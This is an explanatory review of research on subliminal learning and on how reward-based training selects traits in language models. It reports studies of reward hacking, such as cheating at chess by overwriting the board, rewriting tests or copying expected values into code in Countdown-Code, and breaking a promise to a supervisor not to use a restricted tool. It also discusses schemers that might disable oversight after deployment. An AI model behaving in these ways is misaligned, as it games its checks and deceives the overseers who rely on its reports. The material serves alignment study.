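Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora repeated this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs that correspond to no digit. The teacher learns to classify digits in the usual way. Its extra outputs are not trained directly, but they change because they depend on the same inner layers. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

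The student was never trained on digits, labels or the teacher's outputs for the ten digits, yet it classified an average of 55% of test digits correctly, where guessing would give about 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, used a similar network to find out what the effect needs.

| Student | Digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
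| Untrained | 8.37% |
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| Same start, training only the extra outputs' own weights | 8.37% |
| Same start, training only the shared inner layers | 73.11% |

The transfer therefore runs through the shared layers and disappears when the starting weights differ.

These students took many steps, while the theorem covers only one. Kitkana and Arora checked whether the imitation steps kept pointing in a direction that also improved digit classification. They did 78% of the time, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small shared component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A slight but persistent bias in the updates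 was therefore enough to produce most of what the student learned about digits.

Transfer can also fail when student and teacher share starting weights. Zhang and Chen found that as the teacher moved further from those weights, the student's accuracy first rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to a breakdown of the approximation behind the theorem. In another experiment, they trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in a set of clothing images, then trained the student only on the teacher's outputs for digits. In a small fully connected network, the student confused the clothes at 41% of the teacher's rate. Wider networks passed on less, two convolutional networks passed on almost nothing, and a simulated quantum network passed on 95%. Shared starting weights therefore don't ensure that ordinary task outputs carry much information about the teacher's other traits.

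### How number lists carry a preference

A teacher language model's number lists contain information about owls if its system prompt about owls changes the distribution of numbers at all. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scores each list by the difference in its log-probability with and without that prompt. Averaged over lists that the prompted teacher wrote, this score equals a KL divergence, so it is positive whenever the two distributions differ. Single examples have little effect, and the correlation between an example's score and the change it caused in the student was between 0.05 and 0.27. When the researchers trained ten students on ten groups of examples sorted by score, the correlation with the change after 200 steps was between 0.77 and 0.85.

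Much of the information about a teacher's traits is in a few tokens of its output. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues on *divergence tokens*, the positions where teachers with different preferences would continue the same list of numbers differently. At most positions, the prompt and earlier numbers largely determine the next number, but at a few, several numbers are about equally likely and the teacher's preference decides between them. In Schrodi and colleagues' experiments, transfer stopped when these tokens were left out of the student's loss.

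Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, set up such near-ties deliberately. Let $m(\theta)$ be the difference between a model's scores for two candidate words. If fine-tuning moves the weights from $\theta_0$ by $\delta$, then

$$m(\theta_0 + \delta) \approx m(\theta_0) + \nabla m(\theta_0) \cdot \delta.$$

When the original model splits almost evenly between two words, $m(\theta_0)$ is close to zero, so the teacher's choice shows the sign of the second term. Each choice therefore gives one bit of information about how fine-tuning changed the teacher. The researchers chose everyday prompts that produced such a split between two ordinary words, such as "tie" and "jacket", and asked a teacher fine-tuned for coding to pick one.

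A student trained on 5,664 of these one-word answers solved 51.2% of the problems on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark. A control student saw the same words paired with the wrong prompts and solved 45.9%. The teacher passed on a coding ability, which causes success on that benchmark. So the third view also implies that a teacher can pass on useful traits through outputs that don't show them.

### One vector or more?

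Blank, Bhatia and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that the student mostly learns one simple change. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers added to the activations to shift the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured the average shift in activations that the system prompt causes in the teacher and that fine-tuning causes in the student. The two shifts pointed in similar directions.

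The researchers then tested whether these shifts cause the transfer. When they kept the teacher's system prompt but removed its shift while it wrote its numbers, nearly all of the effect on students disappeared. A teacher with the vector but no system prompt still passed on the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference.

On this account, adding an owl vector to a model makes it talk about owls and also changes which numbers it chooses, in arbitrary ways specific to that model. Filtering removes the mentions of owls but not the changes to the numbers. A student with the same weights can predict those numbers better by learning the vector, which also makes it talk about owls. The same changes wouldn't lead a different model to learn that vector. Consistent with this, a model's own vector improved its predictions of numbers it had written under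 the same preference, while the model OLMo's own vectors made it worse at predicting numbers written by another model, Qwen.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute part of this. They found the teacher's steering vector in students whose teachers got their preference from such a vector, but not in students of prompted teachers, even though those students acquired the preference at least as strongly. The disagreement may come partly from measurement, since Blank and colleagues used the shift that the system prompt causes, whereas Hadley and Gultepe built their vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats". But Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to learn a vector directly from a prompted teacher's numbers.

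They agree that the link between animals and numbers is largely arbitrary. When they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student, transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. If the link depended on meaning, such as the association between cats and nine lives, the noise should have weakened it.

A single steering vector does not fully capture more complex traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, so that no student could have seen the task before. The student learned from the teacher's continuations of word lists and answers to ordinary requests, which contained no digits or words related to the task. Its predictions explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's.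 The best single steering vector matched the student on familiar kinds of input, but on unfamiliar ones it explained only 11% of the variance, compared with the student's 29%.

This student needed the teacher's token probabilities. A student trained on the written text explained none of the variance, although it learned to answer with four numbers. Written text was enough for another skill. Training on 11,000 everyday answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters raised a student's accuracy at counting them from 27% to 60%.

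Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a reward hack. They steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where a model can win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the board. Students trained to match that teacher's token probabilities on number lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. The students' training included no chess, and no grader had rewarded them for cheating.

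### Why low-rank training matters

Most of these experiments used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which takes fewer computing resources than adjusting every weight. LoRA freezes each weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. The *rank*, or number of columns in the first thin matrix, limits how many independent directions the change can have. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer was strongest at middling ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning, where every weight can change. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of preferences with full fine-tuning. If that held generally, many developers could avoid the problem by not using LoRA.

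It doesn't hold generally. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, point out that Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need larger ones. When Feng and Springer's team tuned the rate separately for each rank, rank 1 gave the strongest transfer. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Each result uses the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so the results show what can happen more than what typically does.

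Feng and colleagues suggest that low rank matters because it favours simple solutions. A student that can change in many directions can memorise a small set of lists one by one. A rank-1 student has less room for that, and a single shift towards cats improves its predictions on all the lists at once. More lists have a similar effect because each one makes memorising harder. Two other results support this explanation. Penalising large weight changes made a rank-256 student acquire the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student. High-rank students also acquired less of the preference from 40 passes through the same 10,000 lists than from two passes through 25,800 different ones.

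The same pattern holds for the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Blank and colleagues reported that preferences didn't transfer with plain gradient descent and that the optimiser had to scale each weight's step separately. Feng and colleagues found that plain gradient descent did transfer them when training used 100,000 different lists, but not when it repeated 10,000 lists for the same number of steps.

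Other work also found transfer without LoRA. Morgulis and Hewitt found it with full fine-tuning when they biased the teacher with steering vectors. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), fully fine-tuned students of a teacher with a preference for cats generated images of cats more often than the original model did. Zhang, Jing and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning, and their student still beat its control by 4.7 points with only a few thousand words of data. Their prompts were all near-ties, which may explain why so little data was enough.

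### Which traits pass on

Independent groups have reproduced the basic result. On Qwen2.5-7B, Li, Ying and colleagues found that a student named cats, its teacher's favourite, in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a student of an unbiased teacher. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect on the same model but found it weaker on Gemma 3 and almost absent on Ministral 8B. They also found that preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals. Qwen students named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers after learning from a Trump-favouring teacher's numbers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did.

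Some preferences moved away from the teacher's. Qwen students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The training also disrupted the students' answers in general. In the animal experiments, Qwen's share of valid answers fell from about 99% to about 50%.

Many failures to transfer a trait depend on the training setup. Nief and colleagues found no transfer for dolphins or in Llama 3.1. But Feng and colleagues got transfer for dolphins after tuning the learning rate, and Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students named the teacher's animal almost every time. Morgulis and Hewitt saw meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models, yet steered teachers affected all four.

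A test could also miss a trait that the student has acquired if it uses the wrong system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher with Qwen's default system prompt in place. The student named wolves in 50% of answers when that prompt was present and in 13% when the prompt was empty, close to the original model's 9%.

The theorem doesn't predict any of these differences between traits. It limits the direction of the student's first step, but the size of the effect depends on how much the trait changes the outputs on the training inputs. Blank and colleagues offer a partial predictor. Across 16 animals, the preferences that transferred were mostly those that a steering vector could produce in the original model. Steering failed to produce a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and those preferences didn't transfer either. Steering did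 produce a preference for peacocks, but that preference transferred only when training ran for ten passes instead of two. This helps predict which simple preferences will transfer, but it doesn't explain why a student of an elephant-loving teacher should come to like elephants less.

The theorem also doesn't explain transfer between model families, which happens with some kinds of data and may depend on faint traces of meaning in the text. It doesn't directly cover training on preference pairs either, though Feng and colleagues found that a biased model can pass on its preference just by scoring existing answers.

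## The view that reward-based training picks out what causes reward

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a preference because it is trained to match a model that has one. Plain RL only scores the student's own answers, so the student has no other model to match. Supporters of this view conclude that training on reward selects for whatever causes reward, including reward hacks.

### Selection among patterns of computation

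The *behavioural selection model*, which alignment researchers set out in December 2025, applies this reasoning to the computations inside a network. In this model, a *cognitive pattern* is any computation that influences an AI's actions, such as one that adds an empty-list check whenever a function takes a list. A pattern's influence is how much it changes the AI's actions. In principle, researchers could measure this by disabling the pattern and seeing how much the action probabilities change. The model's central claim is that a pattern gains influence when the actions it produces lead to its own selection.

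A coding agent might be rewarded for the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. A causal graph of its training starts with the agent's actions. Arrows run from the actions to the test results and the reward model's score, from both of these to the reward, and from the reward to a pattern's influence after deployment. The last arrow represents the RL update, which makes highly rewarded actions more likely and so strengthens the patterns that led to them. To predict how strongly training favours a pattern, one works out which actions the pattern would cause, then follows the arrows to see how much those actions increase the pattern's influence after deployment.

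If some of the tests are wrong, a pattern aimed at passing only the correct tests gets less reward than one aimed at passing every test and scoring well with the reward model. A flaw in the grader therefore puts the developer's intended motivation at a disadvantage.

A pattern can also gain influence by making the agent pursue something that doesn't itself cause reward. Suppose the training system writes each reward to a log file, and the agent tries to raise the logged number. The log has no effect on training. But if the agent's best way to raise the number is to pass more tests, the real reward rises too, and RL strengthens the pattern. The slogan for this is "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". It holds only if the correlation persists when the agent acts on it. If the agent learns to edit the log file directly, the logged number rises without the reward, and RL doesn't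 strengthen the pattern.

The behavioural selection model explains why patterns that cause reward gain influence, but it doesn't show that RL keeps out the traits that accompany them. In the switch model, an agent that set out to write more comments would earn no extra reward, because the tests ignore comments. Commenting still spreads because it accompanies edge-case checks, and the expected update follows the covariance with reward.

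Reward-based training can select equally for very different motivations, because reward constrains an agent's behavior in training much more tightly than its motives. A *reward-seeker* aims at reward itself. A *schemer* wants something it can get only after deployment, such as long-term power, and collects reward as a means to that. Another agent might have a patchwork of narrow drives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and flattering users in conversation, which together happen to earn the maximum reward. All three would special-case a faulty test during training. After deployment, the schemer might try to disable oversight, while the patchwork agent might carry on much as before.

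The model's proponents don't expect training to reach the optimum. Many AI systems finish RL without using hacks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. What a system learned in pretraining still matters, and any bias neural networks have towards simple or fast computations matters too. Developers also select systems by testing them and retraining the ones that fail. Chance events early in training may have lasting effects. For example, if the grader catches a hack a few times, the agent may stop trying it and never discover a subtler version that would have worked.

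In a 2026 clarification, one of the proponents added that the view also leaves out how advanced systems might change their motivations by reflecting on them, or influence one another through shared memory, much as culture shapes people. This may be a bigger omission, because these processes could matter more than selection during training. The proponent also cautioned against inferring a motive from reward hacking alone. A coherent reward-seeker would probably find new ways to get reward in new situations, whereas a system that had only learned a collection of habits for passing tests probably wouldn't.

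### Reward as reinforcement

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, starts from how reward mechanically changes a network, and suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" instead. Suppose a person trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. When the button is pressed, the agent's network is probably processing the trash and the can, so the update strengthens computations about those and not about the button. The most direct way for an agent to become a reward optimiser is if considerations of reward already drive its decisions.

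*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes and accepts the two claims that Turner draws from this. One is that deep RL agents will not come to value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". The other is that reward doesn't express how good an outcome is, because its effect is to chisel cognition into the network. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern disagrees and argues that a broad range of RL algorithms do optimise for reward. A clear example is an algorithm that plans by searching for actions with high predicted reward. The policy-gradient methods common in language-model training don't search in this way.

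Reward does not necessarily strengthen the computation that preceded it. A policy-gradient update makes the rewarded tokens more likely through whichever weight changes do so most easily, and these needn't belong to the computation that produced the tokens. Even if a single update strengthens a useless line of thought, training does not strengthen it on average if it is equally common in the agent's successes and failures, like the stock phrase in the switch model. It becomes more common only if it correlates with success or shares weights with something that does.

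### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, where it started at 49.4%. Random rewards improved the model almost as much as correct grading did. This is unexpected because no trait affects a reward decided by a coin toss, or correlates with it on average, so training on one should select nothing.

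| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly scored about the same or worse when trained with random or wrong-answer rewards. The gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than any of the models, every reward except the one for correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

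Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to *code reasoning*, in which the model writes Python and predicts its output without being able to run it. The untrained model did this in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Under random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose as high as 95.6%.

Making every answer begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy to 64.4% without training, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code reasoning therefore causes correct answers in the Qwen model, even though it had no effect on the random reward.

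Code reasoning doesn't fully explain the gains. Withholding rewards from answers that contained Python removed the gain from format rewards but not the gain from wrong-answer rewards on MATH-500. Code reasoning also followed a different pattern under accurate rewards than under the others, first increasing and then declining as the model got better at reasoning in words. Accurate rewards therefore eventually favoured something that random rewards didn't.

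When rewards are random, most of the rewarded answers are right, but so are most of the penalised ones, so GRPO's positive and negative weights should cancel. Shao and colleagues suspected that accuracy improved because of *clipping*. GRPO can take several steps on one batch, and clipping stops it from encouraging a token further once the token's probability has risen by a set proportion, say 20%. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024, while one that starts at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. They argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to write. When they removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, and accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run.

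Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They derived bounds on the bias from clipping and concluded that this bias provides no meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes a model's outputs less varied, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They suggest that random rewards do less harm to a more accurate model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by luck.

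Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains on MATH-500 to this contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards shift the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also reports that the official chat format sharply lowers the accuracy of the Qwen base models, so some of the apparent gain could be recovery from an artificially low baseline.

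Neither code reasoning nor contamination explains all of the gains. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, and that model never used code. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised.

Mao and colleagues tested whether the gains depend on the answers a model trains on or on the model itself. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved to more task-focused data. They trained both checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier one gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With answers written by the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9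 and 13.7 points. The gains therefore depended on the model's state even when the data and rewards were identical.

The prompt mattered too. When Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. With random tokens alone, accuracy never exceeded 23%. They conclude that random updates can bring out abilities that a model has but rarely uses, provided the prompt elicits them.

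However, the average results are much less striking than the best runs. The later checkpoint reached 80.0% in one of its 16 runs on the earlier checkpoint's answers, but its average gain was only 4.5 points. Choosing the best run by its test score also reintroduces the information about correctness that the random reward leaves out. Still, a higher score after RL is weak evidence that the reward picked out what raised it. A control run with random rewards would help to check this.

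### Errors that a model can exploit

The fourth view gets firmer support from graders that make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that a grader passes a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it fails a right one. If the errors are otherwise random, the difference in expected reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to

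$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

As long as $J$ is positive, the reward still favours right answers. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 even though the grader reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% when the verdicts were correct. When the grader reversed half of its verdicts, which makes $J$ zero, the model learned nothing. A positive $J$ doesn't guarantee learning, however, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of verdicts reversed.

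Grader errors that a model can trigger have a different effect. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the grader also passed wrong answers that contained a trigger word. When the trigger was "python", true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader. When the trigger was "Certainly" at the start of the answer, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't adopt a trigger that worked only half the time. The loss of accuracy tracked the trigger's reward advantage multiplied by how often the model used the trigger before training.

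"Certainly" is a stock phrase much like the coding teacher's, but with this grader it causes higher reward, and RL made it more frequent at the expense of arithmetic.

Lucky guesses cause a milder problem. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) estimates how many correct answers on multiple-choice tests come from guessing. By this estimate, a model that gets 40% of four-option questions right knows the answer to 20% and guesses another 20% correctly, so the reasoning in half of its rewarded answers didn't earn the reward. In the paper's experiments, a small model gained 7.17 points on the open-answer MATH-500 and lost 0.24 on a multiple-choice maths test. But it gained more on multiple-choice SAT questions (5.28) than on the open-answer GSM8K (2.70), so guessing can't be the only factor.

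### Honest solutions that led to more hacking

A grader can judge every final answer correctly and still miss something in the reasoning. In 2025, researchers tried to train a model to reward hack using perfectly labelled data. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems along with their tests. One test for each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by special-casing that test. When a system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, 28% of its solutions were hacks.

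The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, and used a language model to filter out any remaining hacks. They also checked many solutions by hand and removed two or three hacks the filter had missed. This left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini on these examples with and without the original system prompt.

Training with the prompt reduced hacking, while training without it raised hacking well above the untrained model's rate on new problems of the same kind.

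The most likely explanation is the reasoning that came with the honest code. Half of the reasoning traces mention the tests, 32% include a stated intention to pass them, and 20% identify one of the tests as wrong. In one example, the model notices that the tests expect the wrong minimum of three numbers. It considers adding a condition to work around this, but decides to start with the correct logic and writes a correct function.

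The switch model predicts the result. GPT-4o-mini reasons about passing tests more often with the prompt than without it. Removing the prompt for training therefore means that the teacher reasons this way more often than the student, so the copying term for this reasoning is positive. A filter that examines only the code does not remove the term. If the prompt is kept, the teacher and student start as the same model with the same prompt, so there is no difference to copy.

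The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. GPT-4o hacked more after this training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. But every model hacked more when trained without the prompt than when trained with it. Because the effect also appeared in other models, the researchers concluded that it wasn't purely subliminal, though subliminal learning may have added to it in GPT-4o-mini.

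They also reported that training on honest examples without the hack-encouraging prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the model trained on hacks saw that prompt during training and could learn to hack mainly when told to.

The dataset is small, and the researchers confirmed the effect only on this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They also didn't train a student on the code without the reasoning. If hacking had still increased, something in the code itself would have to be the cause.

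The experiment is filtered imitation with a changed prompt, so it supports Turner's account of RL only by analogy. In ordinary RL, the prompt stays the same and failed attempts make whatever they contain less likely. If thinking about the tests often leads to hacks, and the grader catches the hacks, RL should make such thinking rarer. It would become more common only if it were correlated with honest success, perhaps because a model that studies the tests also understands the problem better.

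### A hack that imitation introduced and reward amplified

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tracks a hack through imitation and then RL. It turns Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used, into a programming task with two files. One file contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the solution, and the other contains the test. The model can edit both, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that it always passes. Training rewards correct formatting and any pass, however the model achieves it. The researchers also check each solution against the original problem, but don't use this true score in training.

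When they applied RL directly to eight models, only two learned to hack. The others got better at the game.

Next, Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks, because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. After fine-tuning on this set, the student models still hacked at a rate near zero. But during RL, the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B climbed to between 80% and 90%, and they exceeded 96% in the final evaluation.

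To check whether the hacks were responsible, the researchers removed them from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same RL training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true score reached about 0.78. In another test with smaller models, they kept the dataset at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Higher proportions made hacking start earlier.

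Imitation here supplied a trait that the students hardly ever showed, and reward-based training selected it because it caused measured reward. Even a small supply can matter. If a hack always passes and honest attempts pass half the time, each round of imitating successes doubles the odds of hacking. Starting from 1.2%, the hacking rate reaches about 93% after ten rounds. Starting from one in a million, reaching that rate would take about 24 rounds, and in practice the model might never sample the hack.

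The imitated examples also seem to have influenced which hack the students used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had imitated o4-mini, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered hacking through RL alone, always changed the target to a number it could reach. The models differ in size, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

The tendency to hack spread beyond the game. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models a few of the tests and hid the rest. A language model judged which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share judged to be hacks rose from 3% before training to 38% after imitation and RL. Most of these hacks copied expected values into the code, which is a different method from rewriting the test. The models therefore seem to have learned something broader than one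 trick.

Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked after the same training, and some smaller models stayed below 20%. So a trait that causes reward doesn't always take over in a given run, even when the training data contain examples of it.

### Testing whether a model acts on beliefs about its grader

A model that hacks tests might do so from a fixed habit or because it believes the grader will reward it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to detect the second cause. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and returns 4.

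When the grader rewards what the developer intends, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that follows the developer's intentions. Højmark and colleagues therefore create a conflict by fine-tuning a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which describe a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer another. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never describe how AI models respond to these preferences, so the model can't imitate a described response.

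Let $f$ be a coding feature, such as building lists in a single expression instead of a loop. Write $G_f$ if the grader prefers $f$ and $D_{\neg f}$ if the other party prefers the alternative, and let $R$ be how often the model uses $f$. The measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the opposing party's. The opposing party is needed because a model that learns only about the grader's preference might infer that users share it and adopt the style to please them.

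The team tested the measure on versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it had been trained to please. For a version that other researchers had trained to hack rewards, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

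They then applied the method to checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Siding with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, increased as RL went on. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then turned out to need the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that values honesty, and the other set swapped the two preferences. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after the first set and 9% after the second, while an early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended much more on which behavior the grader was described as rewarding than the early checkpoint's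 did.

Højmark and colleagues expect more RL to increase reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards helps in many different environments. For example, suppose a model reasons about the grader in 1% of its attempts at a task, and that these attempts score 0.7 on average while the others score 0.5. The push towards such reasoning is then $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.2$, or about 0.002, while the push towards better task-specific skill is about 0.25. On a single task, the specific skill improves much faster. But if reasoning about the grader carries over between 500 tasks and the specific skills don't, the pushes towards it add up to about 1, four times the push towards each skill. The advantage of reasoning about the grader may still disappear if the specific skills improve enough first.

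The measurements come from coding environments, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. The trend with more RL also comes from a single training run, with no comparison model that learned the same skills by imitation.

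A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), stresses that reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model might skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about reward, while a reward-seeker might behave well because it expects good behaviour to score well. The paper's measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pursues it for some other purpose. The o3 results are therefore compatible with Turner's claim that RL agents don't come to value reward intrinsically. But they show that beliefs about the grader can come to drive a model's decisions, which Turner considers the most direct route to a reward optimiser.

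## Whether keeping only clean, correct outputs stops unwanted traits

Khalifa and colleagues trained student models to imitate a dataset that contained fewer than 200 hacks, and the models learned to hack. Deleting such examples before training works if the unwanted trait is confined to particular outputs that someone can identify. But if thousands of ordinary outputs each carry a faint trace of the trait, a developer can delete every bad example and still pass it on.

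Developers filter for correctness, for content, or for both. A correctness filter keeps outputs with the right answer. In the switch model, it leaves teacher habits untouched. A content filter deletes outputs that show the unwanted trait. If it catches all of them, every remaining output has $z=0$ and pushes the student's logit down by $p_S$. For example, deleting every program that opens with the stock phrase leaves 30% of the teacher's programs, and the push on the phrase becomes

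$$0.3 \times (0 - 0.1) = -0.03.$$

The student should then use the phrase less than before. If a trait becomes more common after training on filtered text, either the filter missed something or training on other features of the text strengthened the trait through shared weights.

Deleting bad examples sometimes works, as it did for Khalifa and colleagues. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports partial success with the open model OLMo 2, which had picked up a harmful form of compliance from preference training, where a model learns to favour one of two answers to each prompt. Deleting the examples the method identified reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Switching which answer counted as better reduced it by 78%, and removing everything contributed by the problematic source models reduced it by 85%. The larger reduction from removing whole sources suggests that some of the harmful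 behaviour came from examples the method hadn't flagged.

How much filtering could achieve depends on how much of a model's behaviour comes from SFT. In Gemini's case, a lot of it seems to. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares production versions of two Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. Each pair behaved very similarly on a range of safety tests, even though the production models had gone through further training, including RL. The team doesn't extend this claim to other model families.

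### Correct answers from teachers with different attitudes to harm

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested a correctness filter on teachers that differ in how readily they accept harm to people. To make the teachers, they took 22 unfinished sentences about decisions at work and trained one copy of Qwen3-32B towards harm-avoiding endings and another towards harm-accepting ones. For example, one sentence describes a change with a 2% chance of injury. The harm-avoiding ending is to hold the change until the risk is gone, and the harm-accepting ending is to treat 2% as low enough to proceed.

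In ManagerBench, a model has to choose between an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original model avoided the harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-avoiding copy in 56.3% and the harm-accepting copy in 24.9%. Neither copy changed significantly on reasoning tests or in how often it complied with harmful requests.

The teachers then answered science and mathematics questions, writing out their reasoning. Tang and Yen kept the roughly 6,900 questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and for each question they took one correct answer from each teacher. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. Tang and Yen trained three smaller models with different base weights on one teacher's answers at a time, then repeated the procedure with teachers built from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The table gives the percentage of ManagerBench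 scenarios in which each student avoided the harm.

| Teacher family | Student | Before training | Unmodified teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.0 | 18.9 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
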